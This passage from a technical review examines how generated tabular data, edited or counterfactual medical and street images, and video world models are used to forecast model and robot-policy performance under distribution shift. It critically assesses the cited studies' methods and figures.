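Van Breugel and colleagues therefore train K generators from different random starting points, produce a test set with each, and score the model on all of them. If A_k is the accuracy on the k-th set, the estimate and its variance are

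μ̂ = (1/K) Σ A_k and σ̂² = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (A_k − μ̂)².

The interval is μ̂ ± 2σ̂. If five generators give 66%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 74%, the estimate is 70% and the interval runs from about 64% to 76%. In tests on five datasets, ensembles of five or ten generators gave narrower intervals than resampling the real test cases did, and their intervals contained the true value more often.

However, all K generators learn from the same records. If each wrongly applies a pattern from younger patients to the oldest, their results will agree and the interval will be narrow. The ensemble does give a useful warning when data are extremely scarce. For groups with fewer than ten real cases, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and van Breugel and colleagues advise collecting more data at that point.

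### How accurate were the estimates?

#### Small groups

The researchers held back a set of real cases about nine times the size of the test set and treated the model's accuracy on it as the true accuracy. They then compared accuracy estimates for groups defined by two features, such as young women or self-employed people who work more than 80 hours a week. Averaged over three kinds of model, the estimates from generated data were off by 11.9 points, compared with 20.3 for those from the real test set.

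Sampling error can't explain the second figure. The researchers left out any group with fewer than 100 test cases, and with 100 cases chance alone produces an average error of at most 4 points. On the income data, the real test set's error was nearly the same for all seven models, between 20.6 and 21.1 points, which suggests a common cause in how the comparison was set up. In the appendix experiment on racial groups, real test data for the 86% group were off by about 1 point for five of the models but by 9 and 10 points for a random forest and a bagging classifier. These two tend to memorise their training data, so the training and test cases may overlap, although the paper describes the sets as separate. Generated data probably help with small groups, but by less than the headline comparison implies.

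#### Moving one feature

In the next experiment, the researchers shifted one feature at a time across its whole range and estimated accuracy after each shift. They compared generated data with two ways of altering the real test set: moving the feature's values while leaving the rest of each record alone, and rejection sampling. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Generated data | Feature moved in real records | Rejection sampling |
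|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.6 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Seriously ill hospital patients | 2.0 | 19.3 | 25.1 |
| Bank customers | 5.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Drug use | 5.6 | 18.5 | 20.1 |
| US prostate cancer | 2.7 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

Generated data had the smallest average error on every dataset. Another method did better only for large downward shifts in the cancer data, where moving the feature in real records gave an error of 2.6 points, compared with 5.5 for generated data.

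The researchers had no shifted population to check these estimates against. According to the appendix, they made the "true" shifted sets by rejection sampling from the large reference set. This procedure makes 3S Testing's assumption true, so the experiment shows only that a generator can make good use of a small test set when the assumption holds.

#### From American to British patients

The strongest test used a real target. Van Breugel and colleagues trained models on American prostate cancer patients to predict death, and estimated their accuracy for British patients from a separate registry. The generator also learned from American data only. From the British data it received the distributions of up to four features: age, PSA (a blood marker), treatment and cancer stage. The researchers ran a similar test with Covid-19 patients from southern and northern Brazil. The table gives the average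 error over several kinds of model, in percentage points:

| Method | Information from the target | US to UK | Southern to northern Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3S Testing | A few features | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Unshifted source test | None | 25.8 | 22.6 |
| Rejection sampling | A few features | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| Average thresholded confidence | All inputs | 24.9 | 19.0 |
| Importance weighting | All inputs | 21.5 | 17.8 |
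| Difference of confidences | All inputs | 20.1 | 16.3 |

The models also ranked in the same order on the generated data as on the real British data, an order the rival methods did not reproduce. However, the published ranking appears to cover only three models, which a random guess would order correctly one time in six.

Rejection sampling had a smaller error for AdaBoost (2.8 points against 5.1) and was nearly as good for a neural network (1.4 against 0.9). In Brazil, 3S Testing was off by 17.8 points for the neural network, while average thresholded confidence was off by 3.3. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that the confidence-based methods did badly overall because they depend on a model's probabilities, which are less suitable in many non-neural models used for tabular data. That explanation fits the Brazilian result but not the British one, where the confidence-based methods were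 off by 12 to 14 points for the neural network too.

Few patients died in either registry (6% in the American one), so the researchers drew equal numbers of survivors and deaths from each. This removed any difference in death rates between the countries, an adjustment that a tester without British outcomes could not have made. The method still had to handle any other differences, and it did so with only a few features. The estimate was poor with age alone, which the researchers attribute to a failure of the assumption, but it improved as they added features.

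They list this dependence on the right shift assumption, generator errors (especially where data are sparse) and computing time as the method's main limitations. The computing time is short for most tables, with tuning taking between 1.5 and 38 minutes per dataset. They exclude concept shift altogether. They also consider the method unnecessary for large groups and suggest resampling the real test cases to check. If the accuracy estimate barely varies, the tester can use it and skip the generator.

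### Newer generators

Better generators than CTGAN now exist for small tables. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (2026) compared five generators, including CTGAN, with TabPFN, a pretrained model that needs no training on the new dataset. With 500 cases or fewer, none of the five produced better data than TabPFN in any comparison on a simulated problem. The study measured how closely the artificial data resembled the original distribution, so it doesn't show how much more accurate TabPFN's data would make a test of a prediction model.

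*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025) tested this using intensive-care records. Its generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. It produces 24 hours of vital signs for a patient of a given age group, sex, ethnicity and outcome. For models that predict death or a long stay, the AUROC on artificial patients was within 0.014 of the AUROC on real ones.

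They then divided patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. In each group, 80% of the real patients served as the truth and the other 20% as the small test set that a hospital might have. Artificial patients gave a closer estimate than the small test set in 72 to 84% of the groups and reduced the error by up to half. But they had trained the generator on all of these patients, including the 80% that defined the truth. A hospital with only the small test set would have to train its generator on far fewer cases, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

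How well generated data can stand in for real data also depends on the performance measure. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), a disease classifier's AUC differed by only 0.001 between artificial and real images, but its precision, F1 and a related measure differed by 1.8 to 3.5 points. Those measures depend on the cut-off for a positive result, so a small distortion in the model's scores can change them even if the ranking of patients stays the same.

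### What generated data can guarantee

None of these experiments shows how wrong a particular estimate might be. In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on a model's error. To compute it, a tester needs a generator and a small labelled sample from the population of interest.

The tester divides the space of possible cases into areas, in practice one around each real case, and sorts g generated cases into them. Let gᵢ be the number that land in area i, F(G) the model's error on all the generated cases, and ε the average gap between the loss on a generated case and the loss on the real cases in its area. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂,

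true error ≥ (√(F(G) − ε − B + D) − √D)²,

where

B = √(½ ln(1/δ₂) · Σ (gᵢ/g)²) and D = (â/g) · ln(1/δ₁),

and â is the largest average loss in any area. The theorem requires F(G) to be at least ε + B. It also requires the generated cases to fall into the areas with the same probabilities as real ones.

As the tester generates more cases, D shrinks toward zero and the bound approaches F(G) − ε − B. With 500 equally full areas and δ₂ = 0.1, B is 4.8 points. If the model is wrong on 20% of the generated cases and ε is 5 points, its true error is at least about 10%.

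The proof also shows that the bound, F(G) − ε, can't exceed the error on the real cases when each real case is weighted in proportion to the generated cases around it. In effect, the generator supplies importance weights for the real sample.

The OSYN method generates many cases and keeps those that push the bound as high as possible. In a simulation, deliberately making the generator worse widened the gap between the bound and the true error from 1.5 to 3.7 points. On three real datasets with eight models each, the bound was below the true error in all 24 combinations, by at most 4.5 points. For a logistic regression on bank marketing data, for example, the true error was 10.7% and the bound was 10.1%. The error on unselected generated data was 18.6%, and a lower limit from resampling the 500 real test cases was 24.7%.

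That comparison put the real test cases at a disadvantage because the researchers had filled 40% of the sample with the rarer class, which makes up only 12% of the bank data. They trained the generator on the large dataset used to define the true error, which had the correct class shares. A tester who knew those shares could have reweighted the 500 real cases to match them.

When Hoang Thanh and colleagues trained CTGAN on only the small sample, the error on unselected generated data rose to between 46% and 48% for three models whose true error was about 10%. 3S Testing may have the same problem, because it also trains its generator on the test set. OSYN's lower bound stayed 2 to 3 points below the true error even with this poor generator. But with some settings of its tuning parameters, the bound was higher than the true error, so the guarantee depends on choosing those settings well.

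A lower bound is also less useful than an upper bound for deciding whether a model is safe. If the error is at least 10%, it could still be 30%, and Hoang Thanh and colleagues list the lack of a computable upper bound as a limitation. Their theorem also still requires labels from the town, because the real sample has to come from the population in question.

### Correcting machine-made labels with a few real ones

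If the town can provide a few diagnoses, generating patients may be unnecessary. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) keeps real inputs and uses a machine only to supply the missing labels. It then uses the real labels to measure how far off the machine's labels are.

Let φᵢ be 1 if the model is right on labelled case i and 0 otherwise, and let φ̂ be a machine's estimate of the same quantity, such as the model's own confidence. With N unlabelled and n labelled cases, the estimated accuracy is

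(λ/N) Σ_unlabelled φ̂ⱼ + (1/n) Σ_labelled (φᵢ − λφ̂ᵢ).

Suppose the town sends 10,000 records without diagnoses and 200 with them. The model's average confidence is 86% on the undiagnosed records and 87% on the diagnosed ones, but only 81% of its predictions on the diagnosed records are right. With λ = 1, the estimate is 86 + (81 − 87) = 80%. The doubly robust estimator likewise uses labelled cases to correct the errors of a model of the loss. The tester chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the machine's labels are useless, λ falls to 0 and the estimate is the ordinary accuracy on the 200 diagnosed patients.

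For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, even with a bad labelling machine, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. A bad generator, however, can bias a 3S estimate. The gain in precision is moderate. When Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers, the effective sample size rose by about 50%, so 200 labels gave about as much precision as 300 normally would. The gain was similar for models that predict the effects of protein mutations, and 20 to 25% for chatbots, where a language model stood in for human judges. The rankings of the models also came closer to the true ones.

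These results change if the labelled cases come from the clinic and the unlabelled ones from the town. Boyeau and colleagues simulated covariate shift by choosing labelled images with unequal probabilities, and checked how often a 90% confidence interval contained the true accuracy. It did so 50% of the time with 50 labelled images but only 16% with 500, because the additional data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

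Importance weights restored coverage to 91–94%. For this to work in general, the weight must multiply the whole correction, w(xᵢ) · (φᵢ − λφ̂ᵢ). The paper's printed formula applies it only to φᵢ, which would leave a bias whenever the machine's average estimate differs between the two populations. The derivation also assumes the weights are known, and in the experiment the researchers created the shift themselves. A tester with records from a real clinic and a real town would have to estimate the weights, and would again have very few patients over 85 to apply them to.

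## How are test images of an unseen scanner, patient group or setting made?

To test a model on older patients, a tester can add ten years to a column of ages and let a generator fill in the rest of each record. An X-ray has no single value that the tester can edit to change the scanner. A 512 by 512 pixel image consists of 262,144 brightness values, and a different scanner changes most of them together, so changing each one independently would produce noise. The tester can name the change, such as "another manufacturer's scanner" or "heavy snow", but needs a procedure to make the corresponding changes to the pixels.

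Testers mostly use one of three procedures. Fixed distortions apply the same formula to every image, for example to blur it or raise its contrast. Text-guided editing uses a generator to redraw an image to fit a written description. Counterfactual generation changes only one recorded attribute, such as the scanner, using a model that has learned how that attribute affects an image. The altered image keeps the original's label, as Leest and colleagues' damaged records kept their outcomes, unless the edit is meant to add or remove what the tested model should detect. Keeping the label is safe for a slightly blurred photograph of a dog, but less so for an X-ray, because the edit may have accidentally erased the disease.

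### Fixed distortions

Distorting existing images takes little effort and can be repeated exactly. A widely used set by Hendrycks and Dietterich contains 15 distortions, including blur, noise, fog and snow, each at five strengths. These are useful for forecasting only if models that cope well with simulated snow, for example, also cope well with real snow.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or pedestrian. They took models trained on photographs of European cities in ordinary weather. They scored each model on such photographs with the distortions at strength 3, and again on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The score was the area where the predicted and true regions overlap,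 divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes. The correlations across models were:

| Distortion | Real condition | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that distortions are a reliable stand-in on average, but the other rows are less reassuring. The result for night is expected, because the brightness distortion makes pictures lighter. But artificial fog was a poor guide to real fog, while frost, which lays a half-transparent picture of ice over the scene, was a much better one. This is hard to explain if the correlations arise because the distortions resemble the real weather.

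Older results were more pessimistic. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 models trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs from a repeat of the original collection procedure. The researchers did not compare raw accuracies. If acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one, they computed the model's "effective robustness",

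ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where β(acc₁) is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy reach on the new set. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 76%, and ordinary models at 90% fall to 80%. Its effective robustness is −4 points, even if 76% is better than anything a weaker model achieves.

Average accuracy on distorted images correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to cause a model to make errors, the correlation was −0.05. Some single distortions, such as blur, predicted robustness better on some natural shifts, but none did so consistently.

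Both studies can be right, because they correlate different quantities. Good models tend to score well on everything. Suppose a model's score on distorted images and its score in real bad weather each had a correlation of 0.87 with its score in clear weather, and had nothing else in common. They would still have a correlation of 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76 with each other, which is about what Agnihotri and colleagues found with raw scores. Taori and colleagues removed the influence of standard accuracy and found little remaining correlation. On ImageNetV2, standard accuracy predicted the new accuracy of ordinary models almost perfectly. So artificial snow may well show which model will do best in real snow, but the clear-weather scores might have shown that too.

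### Editing a picture by describing the change

Text-to-image generators can draw almost any setting, but they tend to change more than the tester asked for. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a plate in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of them. The classifier failed because of the plates rather than the grass. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, and nearly all the generated plates were empty.

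Vendrow and colleagues address this by teaching the generator what each class looks like in the original dataset. They keep the generator's weights fixed and search for a new "word" that makes it reproduce the dataset's pictures of plates. This word is a list of numbers that the generator processes like any other word. The tester can then use it in a description such as "a photo of a [plate] in the grass". On these images, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 90% to 75%. When the description specified empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. In a small check, the researchers photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the classifier's answers confirmed that the lack of food caused the errors.

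They also discard failed images with CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in one space so that matching ones lie close together. They keep an image only if it is close enough to both the object's name and the description of the setting. In a user study, people found the intended object and setting in the generated images more often than in images from a web search.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice of what to change in a test photograph. One model writes a caption for the photograph, and a language model alters one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (a photo becomes a painting). An image generator then edits the photograph to match. One filter rejects captions whose change comes too close to the true label. Other filters use CLIP to check that the picture changed in the same direction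 as the caption. In a photograph of huskies pulling a dog sled, replacing the huskies with another breed made a classifier miss the sled.

Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points for the four classifiers that Prabhu and colleagues tested. The generator can damage a picture even when it isn't asked to change anything, so they also passed the photographs through it with their captions unaltered. Accuracy then stayed within half a point of the original. But they had no real photographs of the edited scenes. Human raters judged the original label still plausible for 95% of a sample of 50 edited images. If the other 5% no longer showed the object, a classifier with 80% accuracy would lose up to 4 points from that alone, which is a large part of the measured drop.

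#### Keeping the rest of an X-ray unchanged

Unwanted changes are more likely when editing medical images, because diseases and treatments appear together. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a generator trained on hospital images tends to remove the drain when it removes the collapse. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2024) prevents this with two masks. An "edit" mask marks where the written description applies, and a "keep" mask marks the region that must not change, which the method restores at every generation step. The rest of the image may change slightly so that no seam appears at the edges. The method then uses a model trained on X-rays and radiology reports to score how well the change in the image matches the change in the description, and rejects images that score below 0.2.

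They used this to make 628 X-rays with a chest drain but no collapsed lung. The real test set contained only 16 such images. A collapsed-lung detector that was right on 93% of the ordinary test images was right on only 18% of the edited ones, because it had mostly learned to recognise drains. They also removed signs of COVID-19 from X-rays. The accuracy of a detector whose positive and negative training images came from different sources fell from 99% to 6%, because it had learned to recognise the source. When they added pacemakers to healthy chests, a model trained mostly on healthy people drew the outline of the lungs around the device.

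The evidence that bad edits didn't cause these failures is indirect. For each test, Pérez-García and colleagues ran a second model they expected to be robust. The second COVID-19 detector, trained on positive and negative images from the same source, scored 74% on the ordinary test images and 76% on the edited ones. If the edits had left the disease visible, it should have failed too. The second detector for collapsed lungs fell from 94% to 82%, possibly because it depended slightly on drains or because some edits were flawed. The test is good at exposing shortcuts, but the researchers warn that a drop in accuracy on edited images need not match the drop in a real hospital.

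#### How much snow?

A description such as "in heavy snow" produces one amount of snow. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, make the amount adjustable. They train a small set of extra weights that captures the difference between, say, a dog and a dog in heavy snow, and add it to the generator's weights θ in any proportion s:

θ* = θ + s · θ_snow.

Raising the strength s gradually covers the same scene in snow. They trained separate weights for each of 100 kinds of object and each of 14 changes in weather or artistic style, made 192,168 images and tested more than 40 classifiers. The ranking of the classifiers sometimes changed with s. For instance, one vision transformer lost less accuracy than the models it was compared with when photographs looked slightly like paintings, but more when the resemblance was strong. Testing at a single strength can therefore lead to choosing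 the wrong model, which also limits what the street-scene study can show.

Filtering can also bias the result. The images that CLIP scores as least like a typical dog are often hard for a classifier too, so a strict filter removes hard images and makes the test too easy. On hand-labelled images, a filter based only on CLIP's text matching discarded 36% of the valid images and caught 90% of the bad ones. Dünkel and colleagues combine four checks, two that compare the image with a text and two that compare it with the unshifted image, and discard an image that fails at least two. This filter discarded 12% of the valid images and caught 88% of the bad ones.

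Dünkel and colleagues then compared their generated weather images with real photographs of ten kinds of object in rain, snow and fog. A classifier's accuracy stayed at about 95% on the generated images up to s = 1.5 and then declined, fastest in fog, but it remained higher than on the real photographs. They suspect that the real photographs also differed in size, noise and quality. This problem is common. Photographs of real fog, for example, also differ from clear-weather ones in light, traffic and scenery, and there is usually no clear picture of the same scene. Partly for this reason, *FogDrive* (2026), a collection of artificial driving scenes, provides every scene in clear air and at three densities of fog.

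The fair comparison depends on the test's purpose. To find out whether fog itself causes a model's errors, a tester should hold the traffic and light constant. But traffic and light also change on foggy mornings, so a forecast of the model's performance in those conditions should include all three changes. A generator that adds only fog will probably give too optimistic a forecast.

#### Realistic is not the same as representative

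Generated rain and snow can now look convincing. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a jury of vision-language models rated 93.3% of real rain photographs as realistic, and the same share of rain images from the best generator. For snow, the best generators scored slightly higher than real photographs (92.5% against 91.7%).

Such a verdict doesn't show that a classifier will perform equally well on both. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that a network could tell generated images from real ones with very high confidence. It also describes a deliberate worst case, a classifier trained on generated images with correct labels and real images with wrong ones. Tests on generated images could not have revealed how badly this classifier did on real ones. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce such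 classifiers, and in practice the error on generated images gave at least a rough indication of the error on real ones. Measuring how good that indication is requires comparisons with real shifted data.

### Counterfactual images from a causal model

Stammel and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind for medical images. Their generator, a deep structural causal model, starts from an assumed causal graph, a diagram with arrows showing what influences what. For chest X-rays, one arrow runs from the scanner to the image and another from the patient's recorded sex to the image, with no arrow between scanner and sex. For mammograms, the only arrow runs from the scanner to the image. A set of unobserved numbers z, the latent variables, represents everything else that determines the image, such as the shape of the patient's ribs.

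To show how a patient's X-ray would have looked on another scanner, the method takes three steps:

1. Infer z from the real image x and its real scanner, A.
2. Replace A with the other scanner, B, and leave z as it is.
3. Decode the image again: x̂ = g(z, B).

The method works only if z leaves out the scanner's typical look, because otherwise replacing the scanner's name would change nothing. The generator is trained to reproduce each image accurately, with a penalty for storing information in z. Since the generator is also given the scanner's name, the penalty discourages storing that look in z as well.

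The graph matters just as much. Suppose a hospital used scanner B mostly for its sickest patients. The generator receives no diagnoses, so it might learn cloudy lungs as a feature of scanner B's images. A healthy patient's counterfactual X-ray could then show signs of pneumonia but still be labelled "healthy". Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the graph is correct. They also caution that changing the recorded sex alters whatever differs between men's and women's images in the data, which may include how staff took the images.

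#### The comparison with real images

The chest X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 images, and the task was to detect pneumonia. The researchers trained three kinds of neural network on images from one scanner make (Philips or IDC) or one recorded sex, with three random starting points for each kind. They then measured how each network's average precision changed on the other make or sex. Average precision summarises the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia as the threshold for flagging is lowered.

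They sampled the real comparison images to match the detector's own test set in its mix of pneumonia status and age band, because real groups differ in more than the scanner. The counterfactual set had the same size and share of pneumonia cases. This matching isolates the effect of the images' appearance but requires diagnoses from the target. The detector's actual change in performance at the hospital would also reflect any difference in how common pneumonia is.

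Each observation pairs a predicted change with a real one. There were 18 observations for the scanner, 18 for recorded sex and 36 for both together, where each detector learned from one of four groups. For mammograms, the researchers trained nine networks to grade breast density on images from one scanner and tested each on three others, which gave 27 observations. For comparison, they also applied five fixed distortions: gamma (a brightness curve), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

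| Change | Pearson, counterfactual | Pearson, best distortion | Kendall's tau, counterfactual | Kendall's tau, best distortion | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 or less | 83% |
| Both together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | Lower | 0.53 | Lower | 96% |

The distortions were at a disadvantage because detectors trained on Philips images did better on IDC images, and blurring or brightening a picture seldom improves a detector's performance. The detectors had also been trained on milder versions of some distortions, which developers add to make models more robust.

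The observations share network types, training data and test images, so they are not independent, and Stammel and colleagues give no p-values. The predicted and real changes are also both calculated by subtracting the same starting score, so a detector that scored high by chance on its own test set will appear to lose more in both. This can create a correlation where none exists, but it can't explain most of the result, because predictions from the distortions subtract the same starting score and did far worse.

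The tau values also show how far the method can rank detectors that face the same change. For the X-ray scanner, as calculated earlier, a test that only distinguished the two directions could reach 0.53. For recorded sex, the observed 0.70 is too high for such a test. Even if the actual test ordered every pair from different training groups correctly, its average tau within the groups must have been at least 0.36. For both changes together, the corresponding minimum is 0.26. In mammography, a test that only put the three scanners in the right order could reach 0.69, more than the observed 0.53. So there is some evidence that counterfactual images can help choose among detectors for a given group of patients, but none yet that they can when only the scanner changes.

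#### How large were the errors?

The next table gives the average gap between the predicted and the real change in performance, with its standard deviation. The units are hundredths of average precision for X-rays and hundredths of AUC for mammograms. The last column shows whichever distortion did best in that row.

| Target | Counterfactual | Best distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Philips scanner | 1.7 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 0.7 |
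| IDC scanner | 3.2 ± 1.9 | 3.1 ± 2.0 |
| Men | 1.3 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 1.7 |
| Women | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 1.7 ± 1.4 |
| Men, Philips | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 1.6 ± 1.5 |
| Women, Philips | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1.1 ± 1.0 |
| Men, IDC | 0.9 ± 0.8 | 1.3 ± 0.8 |
| Women, IDC | 3.2 ± 2.2 | 8.3 ± 5.5 |
| Mammography, Senograph 2000D | 3.1 ± 0.9 | 3.3 ± 0.7 |
| Mammography, Lorad Selenia | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |
| Mammography, Clearview CSm | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.6 |

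Counterfactual images had the smaller error in 9 of the 11 rows. The comparison favors the distortions, because a tester without target labels would not know which of the five to trust. For example, blur was the best distortion for the IDC scanner but the worst for women on that scanner, with an error of 12.2 points.

The distortions suggested almost no loss on any of the mammography scanners, but they were off by 3.3 to 4.0 points for the Senograph 2000D, so the real loss on that scanner must have been roughly 4 points. The counterfactual images correctly predicted a loss but underestimated it by about 3 points, so a clinic relying on the forecast would have expected a much smaller problem than it got. The real figures are themselves uncertain, at least for the X-rays, because the smallest comparison group contained only 54 images with pneumonia.

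The generator needs unlabelled images from the target scanner or sex, although Stammel and colleagues kept the test patients out of its training data. Newer generators may need fewer images. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing image generator to a new dataset with little data, and used the resulting X-rays to detect and reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. But these generators still need examples of the attribute to be changed, so they cannot produce test images for a scanner that nobody has used yet.

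## Can a generated video world predict how a robot copes with new conditions?

A tester can prepare all the test images for a pneumonia detector in advance, because the detector's output doesn't change the X-rays. But a robot's movements change what its cameras record next. If it reaches for a banana and knocks it off the table, the next image shows an empty table, and the robot has to respond to that image.

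A policy is the program that controls a robot. It receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and returns the next movements. A tester could show a policy the frames of an old recording and count how often it chooses the recorded movement. Suppose it does so in 99% of steps. If every deviation ruins the task, the policy will complete only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of tasks that take 100 steps. If it can correct its mistakes, it may complete nearly all of them. The tester can't tell which is true from the recording, because it doesn't show what would follow a movement that the recorded robot never made.

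The test environment therefore has to respond to the policy. Testing on real robots meets this requirement, but *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. Physics simulators take less human work to run, but someone has to model every object, and soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate. A newer alternative is a video world model, a video generator that has learned from robot recordings how a scene changes in response to the robot's movements.

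### A loop of policy, video and judge

In closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts inside the generated video:

1. The tester supplies a first image and an instruction.
2. The policy chooses its next movements.
3. The world model generates the frames that would follow from them.
4. The policy receives those frames and chooses again, until the time is up.
5. A judge, either a person or a vision-language model, watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

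Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, define the predicted success rate as the average verdict over many such videos. With N videos it is

ρ̂(π) = (1/N) Σ R̂(vₖ, g),

where π is the policy, vₖ is the k-th video, g is the instruction and R̂ is 1 if the judge sees a success and 0 otherwise.

Small errors can build up because each generated frame influences later ones. Ma and colleagues compared generated videos with real recordings over 40 seconds, using PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy in decibels. For the weakest generator, PSNR fell from 14.1 in the first eight seconds to 6.9 in the last eight. For a generator that kept the first frame and a summary of later ones in memory, it fell from 19.8 to 17.4.

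A generated video can look good and still forecast the wrong outcome. Ma and colleagues collected world models from more than 100 teams in a public competition and had people check whether each generated episode ended like the real one. World models that kept the main objects recognisable tended to do well on this check (correlation 0.88). Those with stable backgrounds tended to do worse (correlation −0.45), because a frozen picture has a perfectly stable background but doesn't show the effects of the robot's actions.

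### Editing the first frame

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, from December 2025, tested closed-loop forecasts against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The researchers adapted the video generator Veo 2 to robot recordings so that it produces matching views from four cameras. They first tested familiar conditions, using five tasks in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typing errors or were in another language. People judged each eight-second video. The predicted success rates for eight versions of one policy were lower than the real ones, but their ranking of the versions was accurate and they had a strong linear correlation with the real results.

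To create new conditions, the researchers used an image editor, as testers do for still images, to change the view from the overhead camera. A second version of Veo 2 then filled in the other three views, and the policy acted in the edited scene. There were four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth as the background;
- a small soft toy as a distraction;
- a large soft toy as a distraction;
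- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, with a new instruction to match.

The researchers then recreated the edited scenes as closely as possible with real cloths, toys and other objects, and ran five versions of the policy in them. The study is unusually informative about new conditions because its forecasts were for scenes the researchers generated before building them.

### How serious is a wrong order?

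The study scores its rankings with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If V(i, j) is the real gap in success rate between two policies that the forecast puts in the wrong order, and 0 for any other pair, the formula for n policies is

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

Suppose policies A, B and C really succeed 70%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the forecasts are 40%, 45% and 10%. Only A and B are in the wrong order. The largest violation is 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.2/3 = 0.07. If the forecasts were 50%, 20% and 25%, only B and C would be in the wrong order, and the MMRV would be 0.6/3 = 0.2. Kendall's tau is 0.33 in both cases, because each forecast gets one pair of three wrong. The MMRV is higher in the second case because choosing C over B would lower the real success rate by 30 points, whereas choosing B over A would lower it by 10.

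A low MMRV can be misleading when all the policies perform similarly. If their real success rates are 4%, 6% and 8%, even a completely reversed ranking has an MMRV of only 0.03.

### What the edited scenes predicted

For the policy that did best in familiar conditions, the video model predicted that distracting toys would lower the success rate the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. These predictions agreed with the real trials, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86, though the predicted success rates were again too low. The researchers report that contact with small objects remains hard to simulate. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

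These two figures describe one policy under four kinds of change, which is very little data. Two unrelated sets of four numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The MMRV isn't zero, so the predicted order of the conditions wasn't perfect. If the only mistake was one swapped pair, the real success rates of those two conditions differed by 12 percentage points.

Across the five versions of the policy, predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated, especially for new backgrounds and distractions. Every version did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict. A developer would learn that none of them was ready for new objects, but not which one to improve.

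The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy went for a more familiar banana. When the researchers searched for unsafe behaviour, the policy closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it and touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. They saw the same behaviour when they set up these scenes with real props.

### Unfamiliar policies

A policy can also be new to the world model, even if the scene is not. Quevedo and colleagues studied this by comparing forecasts from an early version of their system, WorldGym, with results from LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, instead of a real robot. The world model had learned partly from runs of a policy, OpenVLA, in that simulator. They created unfamiliar policies by adding random noise to OpenVLA's movements.

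| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

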